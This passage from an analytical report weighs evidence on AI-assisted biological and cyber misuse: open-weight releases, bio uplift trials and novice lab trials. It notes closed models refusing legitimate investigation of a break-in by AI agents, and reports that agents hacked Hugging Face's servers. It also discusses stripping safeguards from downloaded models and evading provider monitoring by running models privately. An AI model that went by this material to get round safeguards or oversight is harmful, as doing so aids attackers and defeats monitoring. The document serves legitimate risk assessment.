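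Even the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI placed below the "High" level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability, but it did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the model.

This is a good reason to think that gpt-oss did not start the treatment, but a much weaker reason for confidence about 2026. Less than nine months after gpt-oss scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scored almost 11 points higher. By January 2026 an open-weight model had also passed o3, although only on the general index, not on OpenAI's biological tests.

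Comparing each new model only with the open-weight models people can already download can also let risk build up, because every model can pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI's approach rests on "a moving target". They also say that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss appeared with the safeguards removed, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

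The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not block these tasks. *Guardrails Under Test* says that nobody outside the company knows how the model behaves once someone removes the refusals it does have.

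Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A two-week delay gives defenders a head start, but it does not restrict the model once the weights are released.

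Open-weight releases also repeat the test of safeguards, because each generation of closed models has a rough open-weight equivalent some months later. Even if the 2025 releases have no effect on misuse, the 2027 releases may have one.

### What has happened since

No publicly known misuse catastrophe has resulted from an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of such models, and that this should not be mistaken for evidence of safety. They were clearly right then, because exposure had barely begun. By December 2026 it had lasted between seven and 16 months.

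Suppose, with invented numbers again, that safeguards stop nine in ten people who seek help, and that those who get through cause 0.05 catastrophes a year. If everyone a closed model turned away went straight to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, the rate would rise tenfold, to 0.5 a year. The probability of 16 months without a catastrophe would then be 51%, compared with 94% at the original rate. Sixteen such months would therefore give a likelihood ratio of 1.8 to 1 against the safeguard explanation. Seven months would give only 1.3 to 1, and reaching 10 to 1 would take about five years.

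The lack of catastrophes so far is some evidence against a stronger version of the safeguard explanation. If safeguards had been preventing five catastrophes a year, the probability of seeing none would be about 0.1% over 16 months, or about 5% over the seven months since the later starting date. But if an attack takes a year to prepare, only the last four of the 16 months count, and the probability rises to 19%. None of the seven months would count.

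### Why attackers might not have switched

The calculation assumed that everyone who fails with a closed model moves to an open-weight one. If only one in ten does, the share of people who get help rises from 10% to 19% rather than to 100%, and the rate of catastrophes nearly doubles. Sixteen months without a catastrophe would then favour "no change" by only 1.06 to 1. The test depends on this switching rate, which nobody knows.

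Legitimate users do switch models when safeguards block their work. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, closed models refused to help the company investigate because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Constantinides and Quick advise biologists to have a backup model ready for whatever Claude refuses. However, these users are skilled, have lawful purposes, and could discuss the problem openly with colleagues.

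An attacker might have less reason to switch to open-weight models, since closed models are more capable and their safeguards may be easy enough to get round. Participants in a 2026 trial of written tasks reported little difficulty with refusals. If that is typical, then g was never low even for closed models, and open-weight releases removed only a weak barrier. The absence of a rise would then be uninformative about open weights, but the weakness of closed models' safeguards would itself be evidence against the safeguard explanation.

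Cost is another obstacle, but people can reduce it by renting time on someone else's machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Guardrails Under Test* acknowledges that no individual could run it on hardware at home. Through a commercial service, however, the open-weight answers in the biology comparison cost between four cents and a dollar each. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

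A commercial host can see what its customers ask and can cut them off. An attacker who wants privacy, no refusals and the best available model therefore has to run a very large model on equipment they control, which takes money and some expertise. An organised group might manage that, but a lone attacker would more likely settle for a smaller model. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. By that estimate, a model as good as Opus 4 would have run on a home computer by about May 2026, so people working alone gained this kind of access later than organised groups could have.

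Researchers who study how terrorists adopt technology argue that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that AI has so far made them more efficient without giving them new powers. *Guardrails Under Test* replies that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware fits this description almost perfectly, since it needs no account and no provider can withdraw access. That seems right about small models but doubtful about large ones, which are hard to call simple. The article also acknowledges that existing terrorist organisations are not obviously quicker to adopt AI than businesses, which have been slow.

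Removing a model's safeguards can also make it less capable. The modified model may therefore lag further behind the best closed models than the published version does, and most measurements of lag use the published version.

Long projects are a particular weakness of open-weight models. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 was in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking but less reliable. The model often made a good start on long multi-step challenges but solved none of them. AISI saw it stall in the same way and could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. This weakness would affect an attacker who needs help for months more than a benchmark of short questions shows.

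### What nobody can see

Even if attackers have switched to open-weight models, it would be hard to know. Anthropic could report suspicious biology requests because they passed through its own computers, but no company sees what happens on a downloaded copy. A would-be attacker who worked with one for six months and gave up would go unnoticed unless the police seized the computer for some other reason.

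Developers and police will find more people who used closed models, whichever kind attackers prefer, so the record of attempts is skewed. If attackers move to open-weight models, the number of known attempts may fall while the true number rises. A drop in the misuse that closed developers report would be equally consistent with their safeguards working and with attackers having switched to open-weight models.

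Arrests would be slow to show a switch to open-weight models, because they come months or years after the conduct. *Guardrails Under Test* notes this lag in prosecutions that cite an AI model.

### What each explanation can claim

Defenders of the safeguard explanation can fairly reply in 2026 that open-weight models have been only a short and partial test, since the best models are still closed and few attackers may have switched away from them. That reply gets weaker with each year in which models stripped of their safeguards, and as capable as the guarded models of 2025, are cheap to run and no catastrophe happens. Evidence that attackers had used such models freely and still failed would weaken the safeguard explanation faster than waiting would. Support for the explanation would come from a series of cases in which someone turned to an open-weight model after a refusal or a ban and then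 got further.

The lack of a visible rise in serious attempts since open-weight models improved is only weak evidence for the low-demand explanation, because the not-yet and bottleneck explanations also predict it. A rise would be evidence against low demand, even if every attempt failed, because it would show that people had wanted to attack but lacked the means.

According to the not-yet explanation, open-weight models may not have tested safeguards yet, because Opus 4 and GPT-5 were not capable enough to matter and neither are their open-weight equivalents. This explanation predicts that attacks will rise some months after a closed model reaches the dangerous level. Its supporters could name that level now, for example as a certain gain for novices in a laboratory trial. If an open-weight model then reaches it and several years pass without a rise in attacks, the not-yet explanation will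 have failed, and the low-demand and bottleneck explanations will remain.

People who think bottlenecks explain the absence of catastrophes expect no rise in attacks, however good open-weight models become. Their view could be seriously weakened by a single well-documented case in which someone with no laboratory training produced a working biological weapon using advice from a model stripped of its safeguards, even if the police caught them before they could use it. Failed attempts would support their view only if investigators could show that the model's advice was sound. Investigators would need the attacker's conversations for that, and with a downloaded model those exist only if the attacker kept them.

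## Written-task uplift trials across model generations

A written uplift trial asks people to produce something an attacker would need, such as a plan for obtaining materials, a laboratory protocol or answers to difficult virology questions. One group, or arm, has access to an AI model, while the control arm has only the internet. Researchers usually report uplift as a ratio of scores, so if the model arm averages 0.60 and the control arm averages 0.30, the uplift is 2×.

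Developers mostly run these trials on a version of the model without safeguards, to learn what it could do for someone who had got past them. The results bear only on the part of q that depends on what people can work out on paper.

The not-yet explanation predicts that uplift will grow from one generation of models to the next, while the bottleneck explanation only allows for growth. If, to use invented numbers, growth is 95% probable under the not-yet explanation and 60% probable under the bottleneck explanation, then seeing growth would favour the not-yet explanation by only 1.6 to 1, but a flat trend would favour the bottleneck explanation by 8 to 1.

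### The trials so far

The earliest trials found little uplift. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest, of RAND, had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack with or without one of two models. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used the public versions of the models and ran into refusals, so the result doesn't show whether the models were too weak to help or their safeguards worked.

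OpenAI largely avoided that problem in January 2024 by testing a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but a trial with about 25 people in each arm can easily miss a moderate effect.

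Anthropic has published most of the trials since then. In 2025 it argued that a model should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. It gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). People with Claude did better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

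Anthropic then moved to a harder task and has repeated it with several models. Biologists with doctorates write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders check it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, instead tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The dates in the table are when the results appeared.

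| Date | Tester | Task | People | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | RAND | Attack plan | 36, novices to experts | Two public models | No significant difference |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Questions on creating a biological threat | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | GPT-4, research version | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Acquisition plan | 8–10 per arm | Claude without safeguards | Some gain, but critical mistakes in every plan |
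| By November 2025 | Anthropic | Virus protocol | Biologists with doctorates | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Score 0.403, uplift 1.32×, 9.6 critical failures |
| By November 2025 | Anthropic | Virus protocol, two days | Biologists with doctorates | Claude Opus 4 | 0.498, 1.82×, 8.4 failures |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Virus protocol, four days | 10 with the model, 11 without | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668, 1.97×, 5.8 failures |
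| February 2026 | Anthropic | Virus protocol, three days | 10 with the model | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52, 6.6 failures |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Report on a novel biological workflow | 20 biologists with doctorates | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2×, no significant change from Opus 4.5 |
| 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Eight sets of biology tasks | 57 novices | Several models from 2025 | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high |
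| April 2026 | Anthropic | Virus protocol, three days | 12 with the model, 6 without | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.64 against 0.37 on one reading of a chart, 4.3 failures |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Plan involving a novel chemical agent | 7 chemists with the model, 3 without | Claude Mythos 5 | Moderate uplift |

### Novices and the 4.16 figure

Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high. The difference matters when comparing 4.16 with Anthropic's 1.97 for Opus 4.5, which is a ratio of average scores from experts on a single long task.

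The gains were large on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Novices with models scored 0.277, and novices without them scored 0.051. Expert virologists without AI had scored 0.222 on the same test. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the three other task sets that had expert scores.

The longest task was the one exception. Novices without models scored 0.582 on it, slightly higher than the 0.534 scored by novices with them. The researchers had given both groups the published paper that described the method, and they think this turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, a good part of the models' benefit on the other tasks may have come from finding the right source. This would be a real benefit to an attacker who does not know where to look, but a much smaller one to a graduate student who does.

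The study has other limits. Ten people who had no science degree or were still studying for one did the work on six of the eight task sets, switching between arms from one task to the next. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, for example, the best model alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. The novices were also overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time, which would seriously handicap anyone who had to act on the answers.

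The finding that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with safeguards is weaker than it sounds. Participants wrote notes after each task about how it had gone, and a language model sorted the notes into categories, finding no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards for 89.6% of participants. The form asked about unhelpful answers in general but not about refusals, so people who didn't mention trouble with safeguards were counted as having little. The sorting was also rough, since it found refusals by a model in the notes of 22% of the control arm, who were not allowed to use one.

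Participants could also choose among several models, so they needed only one that would answer. When the researchers gave the longest virology task to four models without a human, two refused most or all of it. The finding is fair evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 did little to stop people from getting help with difficult biology questions. It is much weaker evidence about the classifiers Anthropic introduced with Opus 4, because only 11% of participants used that model, and about whether safeguards would stop someone who asks openly about a weapon.

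### How a ratio can fall while the model improves

Mythos Preview is a stronger model than Opus 4.5, but its uplift looks smaller, at 1.73× compared with 1.97×. One reading of Anthropic's chart for Mythos Preview gives average scores of 0.64 for people with the model and 0.37 for the control arm, which is where the 1.73× comes from.

The control arm scored higher in the Opus 4.5 trial than in the earlier Opus 4 trial, so the same assisted score produces a lower uplift ratio. Dividing the assisted score by the uplift ratio gives a control score of about 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial (0.668 / 1.97) and 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial. Mythos Preview's 0.64 would be an uplift of 1.9× against a control of 0.34 and 2.4× against 0.27.

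The trials also allowed different amounts of time, four days for Opus 4.5 and three for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported the Opus 4.5 score as 0.668 in November 2025 but as 0.61 in February 2026. If the control score stayed the same, that change alone would lower the uplift from 1.97× to 1.8×.

Even the 0.37 for the control is uncertain, because *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the Mythos Preview results, gives 0.27. The chart also includes the control arm from the Opus 4.5 trial, so the two figures may come from different groups.

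The control arm also had only six people. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, to take an illustrative figure, the 95% interval for their average would run from about 0.21 to 0.53. The uplift could then be anything from 1.2× to 3×, even ignoring uncertainty in the other arm. With this much noise, uplifts of 1.73× and 1.97× would be statistically indistinguishable.

Uplift measured as a ratio of scores also has a maximum, because no score can exceed 1. If the control arm averages 0.37, uplift cannot exceed 2.7×, and if it averages 0.5, uplift cannot exceed 2×.

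The number of critical failures is a better guide, because a single failure is enough to ruin the work. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 18 possible failures are independent and equally likely. People with Sonnet 3.7 averaged 9.6 of them, which implies that about 1 protocol in 850,000 would have none. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which implies about 1 in 140. Over the same period, the uplift ratio rose from 1.32× to 1.73×.

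The failures are unlikely to be independent. Nobody in the Mythos Preview trial wrote a complete protocol, and almost all participants had at least four critical failures. Since the average was 4.3, most had four or five, which suggests that nearly everyone failed at the same few steps. If so, flawless protocols are rarer than 1 in 140, but they could suddenly become common if a new model gets those steps right.

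### Search engines that contain AI

An internet-only control arm was clearly defined in 2023, but search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results. Zhang and colleagues had their control arm use a search setting that hides these answers, and they logged all use of models on their own platform. They could not rule out that some participants used a model elsewhere, although most of those doing written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage and had little reason to cheat.

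Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. That baseline suits a test of the not-yet explanation, which concerns how far q has risen since models were weak. It suits a test of the safeguard explanation less well, because someone Claude refuses in 2026 can use a search engine with AI answers or an open-weight model instead, and the benefit of Claude is what it adds to those.

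The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people score 0.30 with the internet of 2023, 0.45 with today's search engines and 0.65 with the best model. The uplift is 2.2× over the 2023 internet but 1.4× over today's search engines. If researchers switched baselines without saying so, models would seem to have stopped improving.

Anthropic's control arms may have done better over time partly because of AI answers in search, but longer deadlines and differences between the participants may also have contributed.

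### Ceilings

Question sets have a similar problem at the top of the scale. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but have since clearly surpassed them on most public multiple-choice tests and reached near-perfect scores on many. Epoch AI argues that a poor score is reassuring but a good one is highly ambiguous, because nobody knows how well the tests predict what an amateur could do.

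Scores on the harder tests have levelled off too. On the version of the Virology Capabilities Test that Anthropic uses, experts average 0.221. Opus 4.6 scored 0.48 in February 2026, Mythos Preview scored 0.57 in April and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in September. On one of Anthropic's two long virology tasks, the same three models scored 0.79, 0.81 and 0.81. The models may have stopped improving at this work, but the test may also explain the plateau. When Mythos 5 did slightly worse than its predecessor on that task, Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earned marks.

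Trials with people are also limited by how well the people use the model. In the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic also had the model write protocols on its own. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists with doctorates who used the model, so the biologists added nothing measurable to its work. They also had only 16 hours, while Amodei warns about someone whom a model coaches for weeks or months. Nobody has run a written trial of that length, and more time would help the control arm too.

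### Tests by the company that sells the model

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Any trend across model generations therefore largely reflects one company's products, tested by methods that the company chose and could change.

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic committed to treating either of two results as an important warning sign: an uplift above 2×, or an average below 4.5 critical failures out of 18. Opus 4.5 came close to both thresholds but crossed neither. In February 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 1.8, and its later accounts of the trial give no threshold for uplift. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which was below the old threshold but well above the new one.

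The new limit is easier to defend than the old one. By the simple calculation above, about 1 protocol in 180 has no failures when the average is 4.5, compared with about 15 in 100 when the average is 1.8. Anthropic had also called the original limits highly conservative when it set them. Still, a limit that changes between generations can't serve as a fixed prediction for the not-yet explanation, and critics can fairly ask whether Anthropic would have changed it if the models had been doing worse.

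Developers could overstate or understate uplift, since a company may welcome results that support its warnings about its own products or results that permit a release. The versions tested without safeguards may also underperform. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or did poorly on harmful biology tasks even with its safeguards removed, although it thinks the effect on its conclusions was small.

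Outsiders have started to check the reasoning, though not the data. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's main conclusion about that model but objects that it relies on the subjective judgement of a few experts, with only three for chemical weapons. The review also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk, although the company gave outsiders a version of the model to test for other dangers.

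They also suspect that one automated test gave the model too little computing time, since they estimate that its human competitors had two to ten times the resources. If they are right, the model's true capability is higher than its score.

### What developers concluded

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, make novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

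Neither threshold is defined by a score. Anthropic acknowledges that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview, like many other models, gives such groups "significant help" simply by making people more productive. It therefore interprets CB-2 as requiring the kind of advantage that constant access to a world-leading expert would bring, and judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this.

In June 2026 Mythos 5 came closer. Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using the model and asked them to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, and put new classifiers on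 the public version to restrict advanced biology. It judged the risk of novel weapons to be low but higher than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. On CB-1, Anthropic says only that the results support the view that the model "may cross" the threshold, and it applies safeguards as if it does. On CB-2, Anthropic says no expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert. The median biology expert gave Mythos 5.1 a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time.

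If Anthropic is right about CB-1, a strong version of the not-yet explanation is already false for known weapons, because models can help the people Amodei worries about. But the company has not shown that a novice with Mythos 5.1 could make a weapon. Its evidence consists of question sets, expert ratings and plans on paper, and the biologists in the protocol trial could not finish the written part with an earlier model. Anthropic says a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

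People with less expertise may also be worse at spotting when a model is wrong. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. OpenAI's early trial is consistent with this, since experts gained more than students. However, several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may fail to notice mistakes outside their own field.

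### Whether there is a trend

The ratios from the virus protocol trial show no clear trend. They are 1.32× for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82× for Opus 4, 1.97× for Opus 4.5 and 1.73× for Mythos Preview. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is about 1.4× if it shared Mythos Preview's control arm and that arm scored 0.37. Deadlines and control arms varied, so the five ratios are a poor basis for a trend line.

Critical failures on the same task did fall, from 9.6 out of a possible 18 with Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to 4.3 with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The decline wasn't steady, since Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. This is still the best evidence that models have become more useful on written tasks, because the count leaves plenty of room for models to improve and doesn't depend on the control arm.

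The series then stops because Anthropic replaced the virus protocol trial with other exercises for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5.1, it reported no score comparing people who had the model with people who did not. Biology experts who had rated both models rated Mythos 5.1 the same as Mythos 5 or lower. This could reflect a plateau, or the five-point scale could be too coarse to show progress.

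To measure the trend across model generations, a developer or an outside body would have to repeat the trial each year with the same task, deadline and graders and a new control group, and publish how many protocols had no critical failures. As of April 2026, that number was still zero in Anthropic's trial. If the not-yet explanation is right, it should rise over the next few model generations. A rise would also be consistent with the bottleneck explanation, so testing that explanation would require someone to try one of those protocols in a laboratory.

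## Laboratory trials and the physical bottleneck

Biologists learn many of their skills at the bench from someone more experienced, and much of that knowledge is never written into protocols. A typical instruction is "pipette gently," but Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that how gently depends on the molecule, the volume, the liquid's thickness and how long the sample has been standing. A novice who gets it wrong will damage the sample without knowing why.

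If a lack of this tacit knowledge is what stops attackers, better advice won't help them much. Novices should then do about equally well at hands-on work with or without AI, however good the model is.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) uses an existing classification of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but mostly don't. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as muscle memory. Communal tacit knowledge is what a group knows through working together, so no single member has all of it.

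AI should affect these kinds differently. A model can pass on expert judgement that it has learned from papers and forums. It can't practise for anyone, but it may shorten the practice by pointing out what went wrong. Someone working alone has no colleagues to share know-how with, and it is unclear how far a chatbot can replace them.

### The trial with 153 novices

The largest test took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. This trial led some forecasters to lower their risk estimates.

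The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those filters cannot explain the result. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models before learning which group they were in.

Participants then spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not replicate by itself. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol and no teaching beyond safety training. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could not ask anyone outside for help. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had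 produced them.

The researchers' preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The table combines their figures with those for the individual tasks published by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | What it involves | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Measuring tiny volumes accurately | 82% | 78% |
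| Cell culture (core) | Keeping human cells alive over several generations | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | Getting cells to make the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | Measuring the amount of a genetic molecule | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both a large decrease and a large increase in the success rate with AI.

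The result is still some evidence against large effects. If we give each hypothesis the base rate that suits it best, the nine successes favour "AI makes no difference" over "AI doubles success" by about 2.6 to 1, and over "AI triples success" by about 7 to 1. The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, while the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the success rates observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

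### Signs of a smaller benefit

Cell culture was the task where AI seemed to help most. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). The researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a single result of that strength is suggestive at most.

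Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. They estimated that people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it on a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the same model, there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered.

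Partial progress points the same way. The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but the last step of cloning. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Someone who gets further in eight weeks may finish if given sixteen, but nobody has tested this.

Between week 2 and week 8, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. That fits the idea that watching someone work teaches know-how that text does not, but it also means that some of this know-how is already free online.

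Poor use of the models may have hidden part of their value. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of an unhealthy cell culture is an obvious thing to show a chatbot. But if lack of effort were the main problem, people who used the models more should have done better at cell culture, and they did not.

### What the base rate shows

Nine of the 153 participants, about 6%, completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, and five of those nine had no AI. This counts against the view that the need for basic laboratory skill is an absolute barrier for novices.

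However, the tasks were easier than an attack in several ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. They did each task separately and never had to carry one batch through from beginning to end, and the researchers had simplified the cloning. Participants had also received too little material to meet the original threshold for success in virus production, so the researchers lowered it after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group. Active Site adds that its virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

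In other ways the trial was harder than real life. Participants could not study at home, and they had 156 hours, less than a month of full-time work. They worked for an hourly wage and a bonus, while a determined attacker might persist longer. Neither set of differences clearly outweighs the other, so the one-in-17 figure cannot serve as an estimate of p, the share of attackers who could complete the physical work.

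### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial whose results slightly favoured AI. The ten participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. They had about three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein.

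On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The researchers give the final control figure as three of five, but they also report that only one more person in that group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the total two.

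The researchers had stepped in whenever someone was stuck, so the trial measured AI and occasional expert help together. They concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups, and that trials like this will always be too small and too varied for formal statistical tests. They recommend recording in detail where people succeed and fail. Early on, a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1.

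### Bad hands or bad advice?

Examining where participants failed changes the picture of the 2025 trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The analysts started with the cloning task because part of it needs no manual skill. Before starting the lab work, participants had to work out on a computer which DNA fragments to use and how to join them.

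Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as having requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, only some of which were right, so lack of skill may not have stopped all of the other 44. The notebooks showed what people used in their last attempt.

Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, 33 used the right fragments, 29 also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41% (12 of 29). Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 had the wrong fragments or method, and 17 had a workable plan.

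So nearly half of the failures came at a step where a good model should be able to give the answer. The models had often given wrong advice at that step, and novices were poorly equipped to notice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models did much worse on badly worded questions.

This means that part of the null result supports the not-yet explanation rather than the bottleneck explanation. As a rough estimate, if a better model had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the people without AI. The uplift on that task would have been about 1.8× instead of slightly less than 1×.

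That is probably too optimistic. The 29 people who found a workable plan may have been more careful than the rest, in which case fewer than 41% of the others would have succeeded at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people with the wrong plan would have failed at the bench anyway. Even on the optimistic assumption, two-thirds of the AI group would still have failed at cloning, and the core sequence also requires virus production, at which more than four in five failed.

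Better answers from 2026 models also don't show that novices would do better with them. A novice has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and act on it, and in the written trials people often did worse with a model than the model did alone. Nelly Mak co-wrote both the reanalysis and SecureBio's essay against the tacit-knowledge barrier, so the people making the argument overlap somewhat. But other researchers could check the count from the notebooks.

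The pattern across tasks counts against the simplest version of the tacit-knowledge claim. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells, skills that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet it was the core task that most novices managed, and the one where AI seemed to help most. AI helped least with cloning, which includes the step that people can do entirely on a computer.

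### How quickly can people learn?

Jia and colleagues think that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take days to learn and skills that take years. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a protocol in order and spot common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only the basic skills, and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

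They argue that these skills are within reach, pointing out that US universities and colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

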